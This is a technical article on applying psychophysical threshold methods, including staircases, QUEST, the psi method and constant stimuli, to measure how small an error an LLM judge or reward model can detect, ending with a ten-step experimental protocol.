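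If a group has a variance of 4, of which 3 is noise, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean gets an advantage of 0.25 × 2/1 = 0.5 instead of 1. Reducing the advantage this way avoids hard boundaries, but like clustering, it depends on an uncertainty estimate that can miss a consistent bias.

A developer can better decide whether to group scores by measuring how much they vary among equally good answers and how far they fall when an answer contains the smallest error that matters. Suppose that omitting the opening hours lowers an office notice's score by 0.8. If the scores of complete notices in different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.1, the fine scores are useful without grouping. If the standard deviation is 3, raw scores mostly reward wording, but any group wide enough to cover that variation will usually also include notices without the opening hours. Grouping would raise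 the judge's threshold above one missing requirement, so the language model could drop the opening hours without penalty. In that case the developer needs a more sensitive judge.

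## What would staircases and other adaptive methods add?

An adaptive method uses the judge's earlier answers to choose the error magnitude of the next trial, so few trials use errors that are far too obvious or subtle. This helps most when the experimenter doesn't know roughly where the threshold lies. It helps much less with a reward model, because the margin already gives more information than a right or wrong verdict.

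### The method of constant stimuli

The standard alternative to an adaptive method is the method of constant stimuli. The experimenter fixes several stimulus strengths in advance, presents each one many times in random order, and fits a psychometric function to the results. For the office notice, this could mean testing 100 pairs at each level, from one missing requirement to five.

*Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) gives a rule of thumb that the levels should span about the 10% to 90% points of the curve. In a choice between two answers the curve starts at 50%, so the equivalent range is roughly 55% to 95% correct. Finding this range often takes a preliminary experiment.

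A wide range lets the experimenter check whether the chosen formula fits, but it is inefficient if only the threshold matters, because many trials fall far from the threshold. Levitt adds that pooling the trials hides any drift during the test. People drift as they tire or learn, but a judge's weights stay fixed unless its provider updates it partway through. Elliott and colleagues value the random order because it stops people from predicting the next trial, though a judge that sees each pair in a separate conversation can't do that in any order.

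### Where a staircase settles

The simplest staircase makes the error one step smaller after a correct answer and one step larger after a wrong one, so it settles where correct and wrong answers are equally likely. In a forced choice between two answers, that 50% accuracy is the level of guessing. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues point out in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) that an earlier study of acceleration used this rule in a forced-choice task, so its thresholds may not be differences that drivers can reliably feel.

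The one-up/two-down rule reduces the error only after two correct answers in a row and increases it after any wrong answer. If accuracy at the current level is p and the trials are independent, the next step is down with probability p² and up with probability 1 − p². The two are equally likely when p² = ½, so the staircase settles at p = √½, or 70.7% correct. The one-up/three-down rule requires three correct answers in a row, so it settles where p³ = ½, at 79.4% correct.

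No rule of this type settles at 75%. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, solved this by making the steps unequal. Let the error shrink by D after a correct answer and grow by U after a wrong one. The average change is zero when

U(1 − p) = D·p, or U/D = p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.75, each upward step is three times as large as a downward step. The equation printed in 1991 swaps U and D, as Kaernbach (2009) confirmed on a mailing list for hearing researchers. In Kaernbach's simulations, the weighted rule needed about 10% fewer trials than one-up/two-down for the same precision.

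Levitt writes that all these rules require the assumption that the chance of a correct answer rises with the strength of the stimulus. Mixing contradictions with omissions in one experiment could violate this assumption.

#### Twelve trials with a judge

Suppose a longer office notice must contain 20 items. On each trial, an LLM judge chooses between a complete notice and one with some items missing. The experimenter starts with eight items missing, then lowers that number by one after each correct choice and raises it by three after each wrong one. Each trial uses a new request. A notice with only five requirements would leave too little room for increases of three.

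| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items missing | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Judge correct? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trial 13 would have four missing items. The staircase has changed direction at 4, 7, 5 and 8 missing items, and the average of these turning points gives a first estimate of 6. The judge was right on 10 of the 12 trials, or 83%, which is above the 75% target because the staircase ended four items below its starting point.

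A real run should be longer. Kaernbach continues for up to 16 turning points, halves the step after the second and again after the fourth, and averages all the levels from then on. When the best size for the first step is uncertain, a larger step is safer. Levitt reports that a first step twice the best size reduces efficiency by 25%, while one half the best size reduces it by almost 100%.

The experimenter can also fit a psychometric function to the trials that the staircase selected. Lilljebjörn and colleagues did this with nine test drivers, who compared two accelerations in each trial. The fit gave a just noticeable difference of 5.4% and showed that drivers tended to feel the second acceleration as stronger. But the smallest difference in the experiment was 4%, and one driver was usually right even at that difference, so that driver's staircase could not present a harder comparison.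 For the same reason, a staircase could not have located Qwen2.5-14B's threshold on the requirement ladder.

### Choosing the next trial with Bayes' rule

A staircase sets each level from only the last few answers. QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, uses every answer so far. It starts with a probability for each possible threshold, updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each trial, and presents the next stimulus at the most probable threshold.

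QUEST estimates only the threshold, so the experimenter must fix the curve's other parameters. *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method*, for example, assumed a Weibull curve with a slope of 3.5, a guess rate of one third and a lapse rate of 1%. It used a broad normal prior for the threshold and targeted 80% correct.

Suppose a judge's 75% threshold T is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4 missing items, and its accuracy is Φ(0.674x/T) when x items are missing. The table shows how one trial with two missing items changes the probability of each threshold.

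| Threshold T | Before the trial | Chance of a correct choice | After a correct choice | After a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 91% | 40% | 13% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 33% | 35% |
| 4 | 33% | 63% | 28% | 52% |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the chance of the observed response, then rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. A wrong choice changes the probabilities more because it is rarer.

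The psi method, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler introduced in 1999, estimates the slope as well as the threshold. For every stimulus it could present, it calculates how probable each possible curve would be after a correct response and after a wrong one. It measures the uncertainty that would remain in each case by the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of curve i. It averages the two entropies, weighted by the probability of each response, and presents the stimulus with the lowest average.

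In the example, the entropy before the trial is 1.58 bits. A trial with one missing item would reduce it by 0.02 bits on average, two missing items by 0.06, four by 0.09 and eight by 0.04. Four is the best number to test, even though no threshold under consideration is higher. This is because a wrong choice on a large error almost rules out a low threshold, while a correct choice on a small error is often a lucky guess.

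This reasoning is unreliable if the judge lapses. A single lapse when four items are missing would look like strong evidence of a high threshold, so the assumed curve should include a realistic lapse rate.

QUEST+ (Watson, 2017) extends the approach to any number of stimulus dimensions, curve parameters and possible responses. According to the documentation of OPI, a software interface for visual field tests, QUEST+ chooses its steps by entropy instead of the mean or mode of the current probabilities. For an LLM judge, the stimulus could combine the number of missing items with the position of the complete notice, the responses could be "first", "second" and "tie", and the parameters could include position bias.

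Despite this flexibility, *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* found fewer than ten published experiments that reported QUEST+ results. Only one compared it with a staircase. The two methods agreed well, but QUEST+ was faster and more consistent on retesting. The paper also warns that simulations of adaptive methods may assume an observer who behaves unlike real people. Adaptive methods are easier to check on learned judges, because an experimenter can store a judge's actual verdicts on a large bank of pairs and replay several methods on them to see which finds the threshold soonest.

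### Adapting the trials to a learned judge

#### A new example on every trial

Repeating a pair adds no information when the judge is deterministic, and a staircase run on successive versions of one notice eventually stops adding any. Suppose a reward model ranks the notice wrongly when up to three items are missing and correctly when four or more are missing. A one-up/one-down staircase would end up alternating between three and four indefinitely. It would locate this notice's switching point precisely but provide no information about any other notice.

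Each trial therefore needs a new example at the chosen error magnitude. The resulting threshold describes the population of requests that the examples come from, so a threshold measured on office notices may not apply to medical summaries.

The switching points are still useful if the experimenter finds them for many requests. If the model never returns to a wrong ranking as more items go missing, its accuracy at x is the share of requests whose switching point is at or below x, so the 75% threshold is the 75th percentile of the switching points. With 20 possible levels, repeatedly halving the range finds each switching point in about five comparisons. Doing this for 100 requests gives the whole curve, but it estimates the threshold no more precisely than 100 single trials at exactly the right level would, because precision is limited mainly by the number of requests.

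If a judge's verdicts vary between runs, repeating a pair adds information, but judging a new pair usually adds more. Suppose item noise has a variance of 1 and internal noise has a variance of 0.5. If the judge sees 100 pairs once each, the variance of the average evidence is (1 + 0.5)/100 = 0.015. If it sees 50 pairs twice each, which takes the same number of calls, the variance is 1/50 + 0.5/100 = 0.025.

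Measuring the internal noise still requires some repeats. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per item because a single run can't separate this noise from other sources of variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked LLM judges each question 50 times and found diminishing returns beyond about 20 repeats.

#### Both orders, and a rule for ties

An LLM judge should see each pair in both orders. The weighted staircase can then add the steps for the two verdicts, which are −1 for a correct verdict and +3 for a wrong one. The number of missing items falls by two if both verdicts are correct, rises by two if only one is correct, and rises by six if both are wrong. The average change is zero where accuracy averaged over both orders is 75%, even though two verdicts on the same pair are not independent.

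The one-up/two-down rule would fail here if the experimenter used the two orders of a pair as its two trials. A deterministic judge without position bias chooses the same notice in both orders. If it picks the right notice for only half the pairs, it still gets two correct answers in a row half the time, so the staircase would settle where the judge does no better than guessing.

If the judge may declare a tie, a natural rule is to count it as half correct. After a tie, the staircase then moves halfway between −1 and +3, which adds one missing item. Kaernbach (2009) recommends a related variant of the weighted staircase that accepts "I don't know" as a response, and reports that it improved efficiency without harming validity. Counting ties as failures would make the staircase settle at a higher threshold, so the experimenter needs to report how ties were counted.

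For a judge with a strong position bias, the staircase should target d′ = 0.95 instead of 75% correct. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* describes adaptive methods that estimate the stimulus strength at a chosen d′.

### How precise is the threshold?

Take the earlier accuracy curve Φ(0.8x), which reaches 75% at x = 0.674/0.8 = 0.84, and suppose the experimenter can make errors of fractional size. With n trials at exactly this level, the standard error of the observed accuracy is √(0.75 × 0.25/n), which is 0.043 for 100 trials. The slope of the curve there is 0.8φ(0.674) = 0.254, where φ is the normal density. Dividing the first number by the second converts an error in accuracy into an error in the threshold:

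standard error = 0.043/0.254 ≈ 0.17.

This is a fifth of the threshold. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of trials, so a standard error of 0.05 requires 0.1875/(0.254 × 0.05)² ≈ 1,160 trials. A real staircase needs more because it first has to find the right level and then keeps moving around it.

Other designs with 100 pairs can do better or worse, depending on what the experimenter is willing to assume.

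| Where the 100 pairs are | What the experimenter records | Assumption | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.84 | Verdicts | Slope at the threshold is known | 0.17 |
| All at 1.96 | Verdicts | Accuracy is Φ(bx), with no lapses | 0.11 |
| 20 at each of 1 to 5 | Verdicts | Accuracy is Φ(bx), with no lapses | 0.16 |
| 20 at each of 1 to 5 | Margins | Straight line through zero, constant scatter | 0.07 |
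| 20 at each of 1 to 5 | Margins | Any straight line, constant scatter | 0.24 |

In the second row, accuracy is 94%, well above the threshold. These trials are the most informative if the curve has the form Φ(bx), for the same reason that the psi method chose four missing items. But if the judge has a lapse rate of 5% and the experimenter ignores it, the estimated threshold rises from 0.84 to 1.04. With trials at 0.84, it would rise only to 0.95, so testing at the threshold is safer when the top of the curve is uncertain.

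### When is an adaptive method worth it?

A scalar reward model returns a margin for every pair, and an experimenter who records only whether the verdict was correct would discard most of the information in that margin. With the 20 pairs at each of five levels, the standard error is 0.16 using verdicts and 0.07 using margins. Reaching the same precision with verdicts would require more than five times as many pairs.

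To get the threshold from the margins, the experimenter fits a line m(x) = bx, measures the scatter s around it, and calculates the 75% point as 0.674s/b. If the line doesn't have to pass through zero, the standard error rises to 0.24, because the margin near the threshold is then extrapolated from larger errors. Plotting the margins shows whether a straight line is reasonable. If it isn't, the experimenter should score more pairs near the threshold, which takes little compute with a reward model.

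Some LLM judges also provide graded evidence. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) took both the choice and a continuous decision variable from the logits of the response tokens, which are the scores a model converts into token probabilities. It also varied which letter stood for which side of the image, so that a preference for a letter would not look like a preference for a side. If a provider hides the logits, the experimenter can ask for graded verdicts, though *A Judge Should Know What Changed* cautions that these provide less detail when the judge uses few grades.

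Adaptive methods are most useful when only verdicts are available and each one takes a lot of time or money to obtain. They save more when the experimenter could not have guessed the right levels in advance. In the example, the best-placed pairs carry about 2.2 times as much information as pairs spread evenly over one to five missing requirements. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each pair, 100 well-placed pairs take about 17 hours, while the 220 spread pairs needed for the same precision take about 37. But a pair with five missing requirements carries only about a 67th as much information as a well-placed one, so an experiment that tested only gross errors would need far more pairs for the same precision.

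Saving expert time also requires the expert to check pairs during the experiment. If the expert has to approve the whole bank beforehand, an adaptive method saves only judge calls. The experimenter can instead generate pairs automatically at every level and ask the expert to check each one when the method selects it.

Adaptive methods also make it practical to compare people with models. A person can't judge thousands of pairs, but a staircase needs few enough trials that people and models can take the same test. In *Combination of binaural and harmonic masking release effects*, Klein-Hennig, Dietz and Hohmann (2015) used the same one-up/two-down rule to test how well six listeners and a computer model of the auditory system could detect a tone among other tones. The sounds had new random phases on every trial. The researchers added internal noise to the model until its threshold in one condition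 matched the listeners', then compared its predictions with the listeners' thresholds in the other conditions.

A staircase near the threshold provides little information about the lapse rate, because it rarely presents obvious errors. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that QUEST+ estimated the guess and lapse rates less well than methods designed to target them. The paper's method trains a neural network in advance to choose a sequence of trials, and the experimenter can specify which parameters to target. A simpler solution is to mix in easy trials. With 50 of them, the estimate of a 5% lapse rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

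### What has anyone tried?

Nobody appears to have published a staircase on a reward model or an LLM judge of text. The closest experiments use images or have people do the judging. In *MAME* (2025), people judged images generated from a neural network's internal features, and a staircase targeted 70.7% correct responses. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) had GPT-5.5 assign numbers to visual stimuli, which measures how its estimates grow rather than the smallest difference it can detect.

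*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used the method of constant stimuli. It asked models whether they could see a pattern at various contrasts, fitted a Weibull curve to the share of "yes" answers, and took the 50% point as the threshold. The curve starts at zero and so makes no allowance for false alarms, which means a model that often says "yes" to a blank image would seem to have unusually sharp vision.

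#### Just noticeable differences for multimodal models

In the largest study, *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models that accept both images and text on a dataset of 489,065 images derived from 21,598 originals. Each model compared an original with increasingly distorted versions and reported whether there was a difference. The threshold was the first distortion level at which the model reported a difference, provided that it also reported one at the next two levels.

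The table gives average thresholds on scales of 1 to 50 (1 to 100 for JPEG compression). Twelve people provided the human figures.

| Distortion | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Noise | 2.2 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Brightness | 8.9 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| Text watermark | 1.7 | 25.2 | 20.4 |
| JPEG compression | 52.7 | 41.3 | 44.4 |

The models matched people on blur, did better on JPEG compression, and missed watermarks that people saw easily. However, people and models did different tasks. People moved a slider to find the smallest distortion at which they could see the image flicker, while models answered questions about pairs of images.

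This procedure resembles the older method of limits, which raises the stimulus until the observer reports it. It isn't a staircase, because the level never falls in response to an answer. The threshold doesn't correspond to a particular accuracy, and it depends on how readily a model says "yes". A model that ignored the images and said "yes" at random half the time, with a consistent explanation, would get a threshold of about 12 on average, which is lower than GPT-4o's thresholds for brightness and text watermarks. Including pairs of identical images would have exposed such a model.

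The procedure also discarded answers whose explanation was missing, meaningless or contradictory, which raised the thresholds of models that often gave such answers. Naming the type of distortion in the prompt lowered the thresholds of four models by an average of 38% for blur and 68% for banding. Some models detected a distortion at one level and missed it at a higher one, which would violate the essential assumption of a staircase. Requiring three consecutive "yes" answers protects against a single accidental "yes" but not against this kind of reversal.

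#### Adaptive benchmarks

Adaptive tests of language models on ordinary benchmarks are based on item response theory. They use past results from many models to estimate each question's difficulty. After each answer, the test updates its estimate of the new model's ability and selects the most informative remaining question. If questions differ only in difficulty, the information from each one is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model answers correctly. A question with p = 0.9 provides about a third as much information as one with p = 0.5.

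Such a test can reduce the number of questions, but it gives a position on an ability scale instead of an error magnitude. If the bank contained pairs with known errors, the estimated difficulties would also show which pairs are unusually hard for their error magnitude.

### A protocol

The following experiment would measure an LLM judge's threshold for omissions in workplace notices. It needs 430 requests and about 1,060 judge calls.

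1. Fix the model version, prompt, temperature and rule for reading the verdict. Decide in advance to count a tie as half correct.
2. Write 430 requests, each with a checklist of 20 required items. For each request, generate a complete notice and choose a random order in which to remove items. Replace each removed item with a harmless sentence of similar length.
3. Run a pilot on 30 requests with a weighted staircase, starting at eight missing items. Show each pair in both orders. Subtract one missing item for each correct verdict, add three for each wrong one, and add one for each tie. Double these steps until the second turning point, and keep the level between 1 and 20. Have a person check each pair as the staircase selects it.
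4. Average the levels after the second turning point to get a rough threshold T. If the staircase keeps returning to one missing item, stop and construct smaller errors, such as incomplete details within an item.
5. Test 100 new requests at each of about T/2, T and 2T missing items, in random order and with both presentation orders. If the judge's accuracy follows Φ(bx), these 300 pairs give a standard error of about 11% of the threshold, or somewhat more when the fit also estimates the lapse rate.
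6. Use 50 requests to test obvious errors, with at least 18 items missing, and use the other 50 to compare two complete notices in different wording. The obvious errors measure the lapse rate, and the complete notices show how often the judge prefers a position or a wording when nothing is missing.
7. Judge 50 of the pairs from step 5 two more times in each order to measure internal noise.
8. Fit the psychometric function with the lapse rate free. Report the error magnitudes at which accuracy reaches 75% and at which d′ reaches 0.95. To get confidence intervals, resample whole requests, keeping both orders and any repeats together.
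9. For a reward model, skip the staircase and the repeats. Score every request with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 missing items, plot the margins, and count the share above zero at each level.
10. To compare the judge with people, give them the same instructions and run the staircase from step 3 with new requests, showing each pair only once and in random order. Run the judge again under the same rule.
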